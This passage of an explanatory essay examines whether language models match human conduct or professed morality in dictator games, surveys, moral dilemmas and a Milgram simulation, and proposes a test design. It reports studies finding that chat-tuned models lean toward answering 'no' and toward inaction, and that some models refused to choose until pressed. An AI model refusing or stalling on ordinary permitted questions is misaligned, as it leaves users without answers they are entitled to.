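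Games may also fail to identify the people who are generous elsewhere. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) had the same participants play several games and then face ordinary requests for help or donations. The participants' choices in the games poorly predicted how they responded to the requests and what they reported having done in the past. A model could therefore reproduce each person's choices in a dictator game perfectly and still be a poor guide to who would help when asked.

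### The data behind the model comparisons

Most comparisons in which models play games use human choices made for money or something like it. The people in Charness and Rabin's dictator games, which Horton and colleagues used, played for cash, as did the Indian villagers with whom Polachek and colleagues compared their ten models. The festival visitors in Cera Palatsi and colleagues' comparison played for lottery tickets. Mei and colleagues' very large sample came mainly from students on a platform for classroom games, which often don't pay cash, so GPT-4's success in their test may be weaker evidence about paid conduct than it seems. Comparisons that use personality questionnaires don't measure conduct.

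Each of these comparisons uses only one kind of human choice, so none can separate how much of a gap is due to the model and how much is due to payment. That would require some people to imagine the choice and others to make it for money, all with the same wording as the model's prompt. Without such a test, a finding that a model gives more than paid people doesn't show that it departs from human behaviour, because unpaid people often give more too. A finding that a model gives less than paid people is harder to explain by payment. DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing as dictator in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, and no figure for *h* in the dictator experiments above would make that look typical.

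### Stakes for a model

Telling a model that it will really receive the money it keeps doesn't give it an incentive in the economist's sense, because it can't spend the money. The statement may still change its answer, because texts about real payments differ from texts about imaginary ones. If the model then keeps more, its answer reflects how people behave when money is real, which is closer to a prediction than to a choice of its own.

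The size of the stake can also affect people's answers when the money is imaginary. In *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, Novakova and Flegr (2013) gave 524 biology students a questionnaire about dictator and ultimatum games for sums from about $1 to $10,000. The shares that the students said they would offer depended on the sum. So if a model's gifts change between $10 and $10,000, it may have learned that people talk differently about large amounts, without caring about money itself.

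Training works somewhat like an incentive, since developers can reward a model for some answers and penalise it for others. A model rewarded for every dollar it kept would presumably learn to keep everything. But economists pay participants in the hope of finding out what they already want, whereas this training would change the model instead of revealing what it was like beforehand.

A choice can also count as conduct because it affects other people. Suppose a researcher promises to pay a real recipient whatever the model gives, and keeps the promise. The model's decision then has a real consequence, although not for the model. The money comes from the researcher or from an owner on whose behalf the model is acting. The right human comparison would be a person who divides somebody else's money, such as an employee with an expense account, rather than a player in an ordinary dictator game,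 who divides their own.

Even then, the model would have to treat the promise as true. Brañas-Garza and colleagues' participants often disbelieved plain instructions about payment, and a model trained on thousands of descriptions of economic games could reasonably treat the promise as part of another one. Researchers could ask the model, as they asked people, how likely it is that anyone will receive the money. Its answer might not reliably show what drives its choice, but if it puts the chance near zero, researchers have little reason to treat the choice as anything but imagined.

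## Averages and spread

A language model can match the average amount people give in a game without behaving like any of them. People playing the same game make very different choices, whereas a model given the same prompt many times often gives nearly the same answer. So even researchers with the right human data have to compare the whole range of choices, which they can do in more than one way.

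### Ten people and three models

Suppose ten people play the dictator game. Four of them give nothing, one gives 30% and five give half. Their mean gift is 28%, as in Engel's collection of experiments, and the standard deviation is about 23.6 percentage points. Model A always gives 28%, and model B always gives 50%.

A's gift of 28% matches the group's average, and B's gift of 50% is 22 points above it. But nobody in the group gave 28%, while five people gave 50%, the same as B. The 22-point gap comes almost entirely from the four people who gave nothing. Replacing their gifts with 50% would raise the average by 20 points, and replacing the one gift of 30% would add the other two.

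The Wasserstein distance takes the whole group into account. We line up the human gifts from smallest to largest, do the same with an equal number of gifts from the model, and average the gaps between the pairs:

W = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

where xᵢ is the i-th smallest human gift, yᵢ is the i-th smallest gift from the model and n is the number of pairs. For A, the gap is 28 points for each of the four people who gave nothing, 2 for the person who gave 30% and 22 for each of the five who gave half. These add up to 224, so the distance is 22.4. For B, the gaps are 50 points four times, 20 once and zero five times, so the distance is 22.0.

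B is therefore slightly closer to people than A, despite its much worse average. No model that always gives the same amount can score below 22.0 against this group. Model C, which gives nothing four times in ten and gives half in the other six, scores 2.0.

Another measure, the total variation distance, is the share of the model's answers that we would have to change to match the human ones. If a person gave 30% and the model answers 28%, this measure counts the model's answer as wrong, whereas the Wasserstein distance counts it as only slightly off.

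| | Mean gift | Standard deviation | Wasserstein distance | Answers to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 28% | 23.6 | | |
| Model A | 28% | 0 | 22.4 | 100% |
| Model B | 50% | 0 | 22.0 | 50% |
| Model C | 30% | 24.5 | 2.0 | 10% |

### The same answer a thousand times

Real models can be as uniform as A and B. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran 14 psychology studies from the Many Labs 2 replication project on text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, about 1,000 times each at a temperature of 1. In six studies, the answers to a central question varied so little that they couldn't run their planned analysis. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model seemed to treat matters of opinion as if they had a correct answer.

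One question was whether it is permissible to push a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people. The model gave the majority answer, no, in all 1,030 replies, whereas 17% of the 6,842 people who answered in Many Labs 2 said yes.

A uniform answer need not reflect a firm opinion. When Park and colleagues asked how much praise a company chairman deserved for a helpful side effect of a decision, over 99% of replies chose "a lot of praise". With the options in reverse order, 96% chose "no praise". Six of the nine uniform answers held up when the options were reversed. A researcher who tried only one order could have mistaken the effect of that order for a moral view.

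The problem also appears in newer models and outside morality. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, mostly tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, giving one answer per request. It answered A all 200 times. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 78% of the time.

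A model's answers may not need to vary, though. A person who believes in equal sharing might give half every time without seeming less human, and a model that always gives half resembles such a person. The lack of variation is a problem only when researchers treat 1,000 replies as if they came from 1,000 people, since a real group that large would include some who keep everything.

### Simulated people who are too alike

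To imitate a group, researchers usually give the model a different persona for each reply. The variance of the answers, which is the square of the standard deviation, then has two sources:

total variance = average variance within a persona + variance between the personas' averages

A simulated population can therefore be too uniform because each persona always gives the same answer, because the personas are too alike, or both.

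In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) copied their personas from 7,530 people who took part in the American National Election Study in 2016 or 2020. Each persona included details such as age, race, income and political party. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo then rated how warmly each persona would feel towards groups such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers produced about 30 simulated respondents for each real one.

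The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated ratings varied less. They also depended differently on traits such as age and party. Bisbee and colleagues estimated these relationships with regressions, and 48% of the coefficients from the simulated data differed significantly from the human ones. About a third of those had the opposite sign. The same prompt also gave different distributions in April and July 2023, because OpenAI had changed the model in between.

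Even the claim about averages is weaker than it may seem. *Synthetic Data for Social Science* (Eckman, 2025), a set of slides, quotes the finding that every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human average. Model B would pass that test even though its average gift is 22 points too high, because the standard deviation among the ten people is 23.6.

These ratings are survey answers, so a bias toward professed opinions over conduct can't explain the model's lack of variety. People disagree in what they profess as well as in what they do, and the model reproduced too little of that disagreement.

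### Newer models

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent broad test. It tests 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July 2026, on 12 kinds of task, including economic games, personality questionnaires and economics problems. The human game data came from MobLab, the classroom platform that also supplied Mei and colleagues' players, so much of it may come from games that weren't played for cash.

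In the simplest task, the prompt told the model that it was a player in an economics game, described the rules and asked for one choice. It didn't ask what other people would do, so the task comes closer to measuring a model's own choice than its prediction of other people's choices. The task covered nine games or roles, including the dictator, both sides of the ultimatum and trust games, and a prisoner's dilemma. Huang and colleagues converted all choices to a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged the Wasserstein distances across the nine.

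Two sets of human choices would differ by about 2 points by chance, as estimated by repeatedly drawing random samples from the human data. The models' distances were much larger, ranging from 16.3 to 31.4 points.

The table shows the seven models that Huang and colleagues examined more closely. The first two columns of figures are averages over nine tasks, including questionnaires. Relative spread is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's. Error in the mean is measured in human standard deviations. The last two columns cover only the simple game task. They show the Wasserstein distance when the model played the games and when it described how a population would play them.

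| | Relative spread | Error in the mean | Distance when playing | Distance when describing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 26.0 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.46 | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.31 | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| Centaur-70B | 0.93 | 0.38 | 16.9 | 32.3 |

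Claude Opus 5 had the most accurate averages of the seven and the least variety. Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, kept nearly all of the human variety but was worse at predicting individuals. It ranked 2nd of the 20 models at matching distributions and 18th at the individual level.

The figures for relative spread probably exaggerate the problem. Eight of the nine tasks give the model some information about a person, such as her age or her earlier choices, and ask what she did or answered. A good forecaster who knows little about somebody will guess near the average, so her guesses will vary less than people's actual responses. If the information accounted for 28% of the variance among people, ideal guesses would have a relative spread of √0.28, or 0.53, which is what Claude Opus 5 scored. This doesn't apply to the simple game task, which doesn't ask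 about a particular person.

### Differences between models

Variety can also disappear across models if systems from different companies all give the same answer. In the dictator game, 11 of the 20 models that Huang and colleagues tested, including all nine Claude, GPT and Gemini models, were exactly 25.8 points from the human distribution. The most likely explanation is that they all gave the same fixed amount, probably half. If so, pooling these models would add no variety.

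Polachek and colleagues found no such agreement. Their ten models gave away about 25% on average in the dictator game, close to the human average in Engel's data, but only because stingy and generous models balanced out. Adding or removing a few models could change that average a lot, and there is no reason to expect the mix of stingy and generous models that companies release to match the mix of stingy and generous people.

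In the prisoner's dilemma, the newer models seem to be uniform individually but different from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 were all 57.0 points from people, while GPT-5.6 Sol was 43.0 points away. When there are only two options, the distance is just the difference between the percentages of people and replies that chose one of them. Since 57 and 43 add up to 100, the obvious reading is that the Claude models always played one card and GPT-5.6 Sol always played the other. (A model that mixed the two cards could also be 43 points away, so this is an inference.)

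On that reading, 43% of people played the Claude models' card. That card was probably the cooperative one, since people cooperated about 45% of the time in Xie and colleagues' earlier comparison with five chatbots. A user who tested only one company's model would conclude either that language models always cooperate or that they never do, depending on the company.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest remedy is to make the model's choice of words more random. This works if the model already gives some probability to the missing answers, but it often gives them almost none. On some of the questions Jang and colleagues put to GPT-4o, the model's top answer was over a million times as likely as the next (a difference of more than 14 in natural log probability).

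Temperature divides that difference. For a 70/30 split between two answers, the logarithms have to differ by ln(70/30), or about 0.85, so a gap of 14 would need a temperature of 14/0.85, or roughly 17. OpenAI's software allows at most 2, and at that setting the less likely answer would appear only about once in 1,100 replies.

Temperature is also unrelated to the reasons people differ. If model B's second most likely gift is 60%, raising the temperature would produce more gifts of 60%, but matching the human group requires more gifts of nothing. The standard deviation could reach 23.6 while the model still left out every selfish person. Like a matching mean, a matching relative spread is therefore not enough on its own.

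### Adding personas and changing the wording

Personas based on age, sex or education often do little to vary a model's answers. When Park and colleagues repeated the question about pushing a man in front of a trolley with random combinations of such traits, all 982 replies were still that it was wrong. The personas Ma used had no detectable effect on how much GPT-4o gave in the dictator game.

Jang and colleagues directly measured how much GPT-4o's answers varied within each persona. They gave the model personas and questions from American opinion surveys, and repeated 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each. In 57% of the combinations, the model gave the same answer every time. Across all their questions, 46% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real survey. Copying the personas from the people who had answered each question did not improve the match.

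Varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt reduced the share of wrong answers from 46% to 36%, at no extra cost. This remedy is slightly strange because it relies on the model reacting to details that shouldn't matter. But the gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real gaps, so the added variety wasn't pure noise.

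Giving the model a persona with a stated motive has a much stronger effect, as in Horton and colleagues' dictator games and Ou and colleagues' trust games. But the researcher then has to know how many selfish personas to include.

### Asking for the whole distribution

A researcher can ask a model once what percentage of people would choose each option, instead of asking it to play 200 times. For most models, this matches people far more closely. In Jang and colleagues' test with opinion surveys, GPT-4o put 22% of answers in the wrong place when it described the distribution, compared with 46% when it answered as one persona after another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's distance from people in the game task fell from 21.3 to 5.4. Only the models trained on human behaviour tended to get worse, and Centaur's distance nearly doubled.

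So the models can describe much of what is missing from their choices. But such a description predicts what other people would do, so it isn't evidence of what the model itself would choose. It also doesn't help simulate people who react to each other, because that requires separate individuals who each make a choice.

### Mixing agents to fit human data

Horton and colleagues' mixture of selfish and fair personas is another remedy, and Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, develop it further. They write several prompts and record the distribution of answers that each one produces. They then look for the weights that bring the combined answers as close as possible to the human data:

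minimise d(P, Σ wₖPₖ)

where P is the human distribution, Pₖ is the distribution that prompt k produces, wₖ is the weight on that prompt and d is a measure of the distance between distributions. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one.

A mixture can make use of a model's uniformity, because the individual agents don't have to vary. In the ten-person example, model C combines a selfish agent that always gives nothing, with a weight of 0.4, and a fair agent that always gives half, with a weight of 0.6.

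Researchers risk overfitting because they can find prompts to fit almost any data. Manning and Horton give the example of an agent that offers a random amount between $6 and $9, which could match people perfectly in a $20 dictator game but would make no sense in a $5 one. An agent that is "self-interested but fair" could play both. They therefore base their prompts on an existing theory of behaviour, fit the weights on one game and check them on a different one.

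Their main test used GPT-4o and a game in which each player requests between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other earns 20 more. The best request depends on how many steps ahead the other player thinks, so the agents' prompts described different depths of reasoning. The researchers fitted the mixture to fewer than 200 human choices. Months later, they generated 883,320 new games that varied the rules, picked 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people each play one.

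On average, the mixture assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the prompts, and 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium did. This is strong evidence that a mixture can work in new situations, because hardly any of the games could have been in the training data and random selection prevented the researchers from choosing favourable ones. But the games test strategic reasoning, and the share of selfish people could vary more between moral situations than the share of people who think two steps ahead. Manning and Horton report that the approach also reduced errors in games about dividing money that were based on Charness and Rabin's experiments.

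Developers can also train a model on human choices. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 649,000 examples from games, questionnaires and research papers, the match with human distributions improved by 46% to 63%, but predictions of individuals improved by only 4% to 12%. It seems much easier to teach a model how many people are selfish than which people are. Like the fitted mixtures, these models get their variety from human data that researchers supplied, so their success is weak evidence of what an ordinary chatbot has learned by itself.

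### The missing selfish minority

A model that gives half every time leaves out the minority of people who keep everything. This could happen because the model repeats professed morality, since keeping everything is the choice people condemn most, but it could also happen because the model exaggerates whatever is most common. GPT-4o also produces one number more than others and doesn't answer B, and neither pattern reflects anyone's ideals.

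The most common choice in the dictator game varies between samples. In Kovacs and colleagues' six countries, it was to give half. In Engel's data, it was to give nothing, which 36% of dictators did, while at most 22% gave half. A model that had learned from results like Engel's and exaggerated the most common choice would keep all the money. If a model always gives half, that is therefore some evidence that it follows an ideal when the comparison is with Engel's players, but hardly any when it is with the six-country sample.

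In the six-country sample, 9% of dictators gave nothing and 8% gave everything. A model that was merely too uniform should fail to reproduce both groups. Most of Einwiller and colleagues' models failed to reproduce the selfish group but still gave more than half some of the time, which is harder to explain without some preference for approved answers. In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing every time and so failed to reproduce the fair-minded people instead, which shows that a model can be extremely uniform without being idealistic.

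The best tests are games in which most people do something they don't approve of. In FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment with electric shocks, everybody who faced the real choice kept some money, but only 7% of those who read a short description said they would. A model that exaggerated common conduct would keep some money every time, and one that exaggerated professed morality would give it all up. The prisoner's dilemma on MobLab is a milder case. If the Claude models did always cooperate there, as only a minority of people did, they weren't simply exaggerating the most common behaviour. Always cooperating fits professed morality better, although the prompt asked only about the first of five rounds, where cooperating can also be good strategy.

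## Moral dilemmas and everyday moral scenarios

Economists record what people do in economic games, but researchers seldom have such a record for moral scenarios. For example, a psychologist describes a runner who takes a shortcut to win a marathon, then asks readers how wrong this is or what they would do in his place. Both kinds of answer are professed morality, because the psychologist doesn't observe what the readers do in a real race. If a model's answers agree with theirs, it has learned something about what people profess, but the agreement doesn't show whether the model would also match their conduct. Disagreement is more informative because it is direct evidence against the view that models repeat what people profess.

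### Ratings of right and wrong

The best-known case of agreement comes from an early model, GPT-3.5 (the text-davinci-003 version). In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) took 464 short scenarios, along with people's ratings of them, from five published papers. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The researchers showed the model 16 other scenarios as examples and had it rate the 464. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. The researchers also checked whether the model had memorised the scenarios and concluded that memorisation didn't explain the result.

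GPT-3.5's moral judgments differed from people's on some conflicts of loyalty. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and its judgments of killing enemies in war were harsher than people's. Dillion and colleagues call the correlation between GPT-3.5's judgments and people's "just one anecdote". They suggest that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend on features that a description makes obvious, such as whether somebody acted on purpose and whether a vulnerable person got hurt. They also expected language models to be poorly suited to studying behaviour such as littering. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, replied that human subjects remain indispensable in several ways.

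### Changing a few words

If a model understands what makes an act wrong, its rating should change when the act changes, even if most of the words stay the same. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 of the same scenarios by putting each into a standard form and then altering a word or two to change its meaning. In one original, "Person X" cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him, and in the reworded version Person X does it to shave him.

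The researchers recruited 400 Americans online and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times. The researchers warned both the people and the models that some of the behaviour would seem bizarre and that the surprising words were not errors.

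People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48 when its purpose changed from shaming to shaving. GPT-4o-mini's rating rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. The table shows the results for all 30 scenarios.

| | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
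| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's ratings of the original and reworded scenarios correlated at 0.54. A model that simply repeated people's ratings of the originals would therefore score 0.54 on the reworded versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini did no better. Llama and Centaur did slightly better, and Centaur's training on human choices in psychology experiments seems to have made almost no difference here.

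The near-perfect correlations on the original scenarios are also less impressive than they look. People's average ratings of these 30 were all either −1.96 or lower, or 2.40 or higher, with nothing in between. We calculate from the published averages that a rater who gave every good deed +4 and every bad deed −4 would correlate with people at 0.99, the same as the best models. GPT-4o-mini came fairly close to rating in this way. Its ratings of the originals were 3.8 points from neutral on average, compared with 2.9 for people. A correlation can't detect this, because it measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. (Dillion and colleagues' full set of 464 may have been a harder test, since it varied more in severity.)

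One objection is that some of the reworded scenarios are absurd. In one, Person X closes a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in, and the human standard for that is unclear. People also disagreed with each other more about the reworded scenarios than about the originals. But other changes were ordinary. When "wrongfully" was changed to "rightfully" in a scenario about a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81.

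Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning, and that psychologists shouldn't use them as participants. That is a broad conclusion to draw from four models. The general-purpose ones date from 2024 or earlier, Centaur was built on one of them, and a newer model that reasons before it answers might well respond to the changed word. In the models they tested, though, agreement with people's ratings of familiar scenarios poorly predicted agreement on new ones. GPT-4o-mini repeated what people profess about a sentence it had probably seen many times, rather than about the reworded one in the prompt.

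### Helping others and doing nothing

Dilemmas are harder to judge than obviously good or bad deeds because there are reasons for both options. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models to imitate people's decisions in such cases or to advise on them. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes the four experiments. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 Instruct and 285 people from a representative American sample answered 22 problems. Nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or whether to report wrongdoing at work.

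The models were more altruistic than people in the nine problems about the common good, mainly when altruism meant doing nothing. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in a job that the person hated but that helped many people.

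A preference for doing nothing can't explain these figures alone. It would make the models more altruistic than people when helping required no action but less altruistic when it did, and they weren't less altruistic in the second case. Something else must also have made them more altruistic. Suppose, for illustration, that the two tendencies add up in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the altruistic choice. The log-odds are 0 at 50% and about 4.9 at 99.25%, so each tendency is worth about 2.4. Without the preference for doing nothing, the models would choose the altruistic option about 92% of the time.

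The human participants only imagined the choices, so they had no more to lose than the models did. Payment therefore can't explain why the models were more altruistic, though it might when researchers compare a model with people who play the dictator game for money. The models seem to have been more altruistic than people say they would be. They may still have followed what people say is right, but the accounts of the experiment don't include people's views on that.

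In the 13 moral dilemmas, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Psychologists call this omission bias, which *CogBias* (2026) defines as the tendency to judge harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful actions. It is easy to confuse with a preference for leaving things as they are, because doing nothing usually keeps them that way. A model's recommendation to stay in a job could reflect either preference, or just the good that the job does.

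People have omission bias too, so here the models exaggerated a human tendency. But the models also had a bias towards answering "no", which people hardly showed. 404 Media gives the example of somebody on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer no when asked whether to leave the call and help, then contradict itself by also answering no when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help.

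A second experiment, with 474 new participants, found the same two biases in the models when the researchers reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. A third used everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The average difference between the two forms of a question was 4.6 percentage points for people, and from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. The models' sensitivity to wording is hard to describe as repeating any human standard, professed or practised, because people don't generally think that the right thing to do depends on which option the question mentions.

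Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change which one a model chose. They argue that, because of such effects, earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments don't hold up. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally refused to choose, replying that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then told them to pick an option. An answer that a model gives only when pressed may be poor evidence of what it would do unprompted.

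In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version Meta tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the base model and Centaur did not. This suggests that post-training caused the biases, although the experiment compared models from only one family.

Raters who teach models to give approved answers could produce a bias towards "no" even though people themselves show little of it, because a rater usually judges replies to one question at a time. One rater may approve of a cautious "no" to the question about leaving the call, and another may approve of a cautious "no" to the question about staying on it. A model trained on both judgments could learn to contradict itself, even though neither rater did. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's replies are not enough to detect such biases,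 and that developers should test for inconsistent answers directly.

### Simulating Milgram's experiment

None of these studies recorded conduct, so they can't show whether a model matches it. Milgram's obedience experiment did record conduct. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), 40 men aged 20 to 50 took part in the original version at Yale University, and the shocks they believed they were giving another man rose to 450 volts. Milgram mentioned a conjecture that people wouldn't generally go beyond 240 volts. All 40 went to at least 300 volts, and 26 of them, or 65%, continued to 450 volts.

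In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had a language model act out Milgram's obedience experiment with 100 simulated participants, who differed only in surname and title, such as Mr. Lopez or Ms. Wagner. The prompt described the laboratory and the instructions, and the model wrote what the participant did at each of the 30 shock levels. The same model then classified each response as a shock or a refusal and judged whether the participant had ended the experiment. If the participant refused, a program added one of Milgram's standard orders to continue.

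In a simulation of Milgram's obedience experiment with text-davinci-002, a model from 2022, 75 of the 100 simulated participants obeyed to the end, compared with 65% of the 40 people in the original experiment. The standard error of the difference is about nine percentage points, so the two rates are statistically compatible. The simulated participants who stopped also did so at a similar stage to the human ones. At 300 volts, the victim pounds on the wall and stops answering questions. Nobody in Milgram's experiment stopped before that shock, and 23 of the 25 simulated participants who stopped did so after it.

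If the model had repeated what people expect of a decent person, hardly any simulated participants would have reached 450 volts. The simulation is therefore one of the clearest cases of a model reproducing conduct instead of professed morality. However, the model was writing about a participant, Mr. Lopez, rather than deciding for itself, so its answer is closer to a prediction than to its own choice.

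The experiment is also a weak test because it is famous. Aher and colleagues say that the models had almost certainly seen descriptions of it in training. People still write about it because they were surprised that most participants obeyed, so a model trained on those descriptions has also seen the result.

The researchers' alternative scenario about sleepiness and driving only partly solves this problem. Participants are told to "submerge" a driver when he drives dangerously, and 75 of the 100 simulated participants again obeyed to the end. But the scenario has the same structure as the original, with an authority figure, escalating punishments and a victim who stops responding, and the researchers acknowledge the resemblance. They also ran it only on the model, so there is no human obedience rate to compare with the 75%.

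Obedience in the simulation could partly be repetition. By the 20th shock, the prompt contains a long series of sentences in which Mr. Lopez gives a shock and moves on to the next question, and another such sentence is an obvious way to continue. Small differences in the chance of stopping have large effects over 30 steps. If participants had a 1% chance of stopping at each level, 74% would finish (0.99³⁰), but with a 5% chance, only 21% would. A slightly different prompt might therefore have changed the total greatly. But repetition can't explain why the participants who stopped mostly waited until the victim protested, so when participants stopped is better evidence than how many finished.

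More recent work confirms that recognizing an experiment can change how a model behaves. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran versions of classic psychology experiments on language-model agents in 41,904 trials. Some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. One appeared only if the model agreed to take part, and a one-sentence persona could remove or reverse an effect. When a model behaves like people only if the prompt names the experiment, its behavior reflects what it has learned about the experiment more than what it has learned about people.

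Newer models aren't necessarily better at this kind of simulation. Aher and colleagues also asked simulated people to guess the melting point of aluminium in degrees Celsius. The median guess among real people was 240. At least half of the people simulated by ChatGPT and by GPT-4 gave the correct answer, 660, which almost nobody knows. The researchers suspect that training models to be truthful made them worse at imitating ignorance. Training them to be harmless could similarly make them worse at imitating people who do harm, but the aluminium question doesn't test that.

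### A proper test

The other scenarios with a record of real conduct, such as the experiments with caged mice and with electric shocks for money, have also been published. A proper test needs a new scenario and three measurements from people: what they think is right, what they say they would do, and what they actually do.

The scenario can be quite dull. One of Schröder and colleagues' 30 originals describes a man who tells a shop owner that she gave him too much change, which people rated at 2.85. Suppose that researchers write their own version, in which an organisation overpays somebody by £5 for filling in a survey. They divide volunteers at random into three groups. The first group says whether the person ought to report the mistake, and the second says whether they would report it themselves. The third group fills in a survey, really does receive £5 too much, and has an easy way to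 report it. The groups have to be separate because asking people what is right can change what they then do. (An ethics committee would also have to accept the small deception.)

Let *j* be the percentage who say that a person ought to report the mistake, *h* the percentage who say they would, and *c* the percentage who do. If the model says it would report the mistake in *m*% of its replies, its position between the two human choices is

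*s* = (*m* − *c*)/(*h* − *c*)

which is 0 if the model matches conduct and 1 if it matches imagined choices. With invented figures of 95% for *j*, 80% for *h* and 40% for *c*, a model that reports the mistake 44% of the time scores 0.1. One that reports it 95% of the time scores about 1.4, which is where people's moral judgments lie. The dilemmas about the common good had no figure for *c* at all, and Milgram's experiment, as Aher and colleagues used it, had no figure for *h*.

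The formula works only if people's words and actions differ widely, because dividing by a small difference makes *s* unreliable. The groups also have to be large. The standard error of a percentage is about three points with 200 people in each group, but it can be about 11 with 20, the number who faced real shocks in FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment.

The model should read the same description as the people who imagine the choice, and also a fuller one that includes what the third group saw, since people's imagined choices become more realistic when a scenario has more detail. The researchers would need to ask each question in both its "yes" and "no" forms and vary the labels, or they might measure a preference for the word "no". They should also ask separately for the model's judgment, its own choice and its prediction of what people do.

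With only one scenario, a model might land near *c* by luck, so several would be better. Some should be scenarios in which people behave better than they say they would, so that a model can't succeed just by being a little less kind than people's stated ideals. The researchers must keep the scenarios and the human results private until they have tested the model. Once they publish, later models may learn the answers in training, and the next test will need new scenarios and new people.

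## Predicting what people do and choosing for oneself

Suppose most people who are overpaid £5 for filling in a survey keep quiet about it, but a language model answers that it would report the mistake. The model may wrongly predict that most people would report it too, or it may correctly predict that they would keep quiet and still give a different answer for itself. Its answer about itself is the same in both cases, so researchers also have to ask it what other people would do.

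### Three questions about one act

One way to do this is to ask the same model "Is it right?", "Do people do it?" and "Do you do it?" about the same act. The first question is about an injunctive norm, the second about a descriptive norm and the third about the model's own choice. The table shows how we could interpret the answers in the survey example if most people say reporting is right but few of them do it.

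| Is it right to report the mistake? | Do people report it? | Do you report it? | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | The model knows how people behave, but its own choice follows the ideal |
| Yes | No | No | The model knows the ideal, but its own choice follows conduct |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model is wrong about people, and its own choice could follow either standard |
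| Yes | Yes | No | The model is wrong about people, and its own choice follows neither of its other answers |

A model that answers yes to every question is hard to interpret. It may be following an ideal or copying the conduct it predicts, and both lead to the same answer if it predicts that people will live up to their ideals. The questions are most useful when a model answers the first two differently.

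Percentages allow a finer comparison. If *c*% of people report the mistake, the model predicts that *p*% do, and the model says it would report it in *m*% of its replies, then

*m* − *c* = (*m* − *p*) + (*p* − *c*)

The gap between a model's choices and people's conduct has two parts. The first is how far the model's choices depart from its prediction of what people do, and the second is how wrong that prediction is. Suppose 40% of people report a mistake and the model reports it 95% of the time, a gap of 55 points. If the model predicts that 45% of people report it, the prediction is roughly right, and 50 of the 55 points come from choosing differently. If it predicts 90%, 50 of the points come from being wrong about people.

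*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) instead takes its predictions from the probabilities that base and post-trained models give to recorded human choices.

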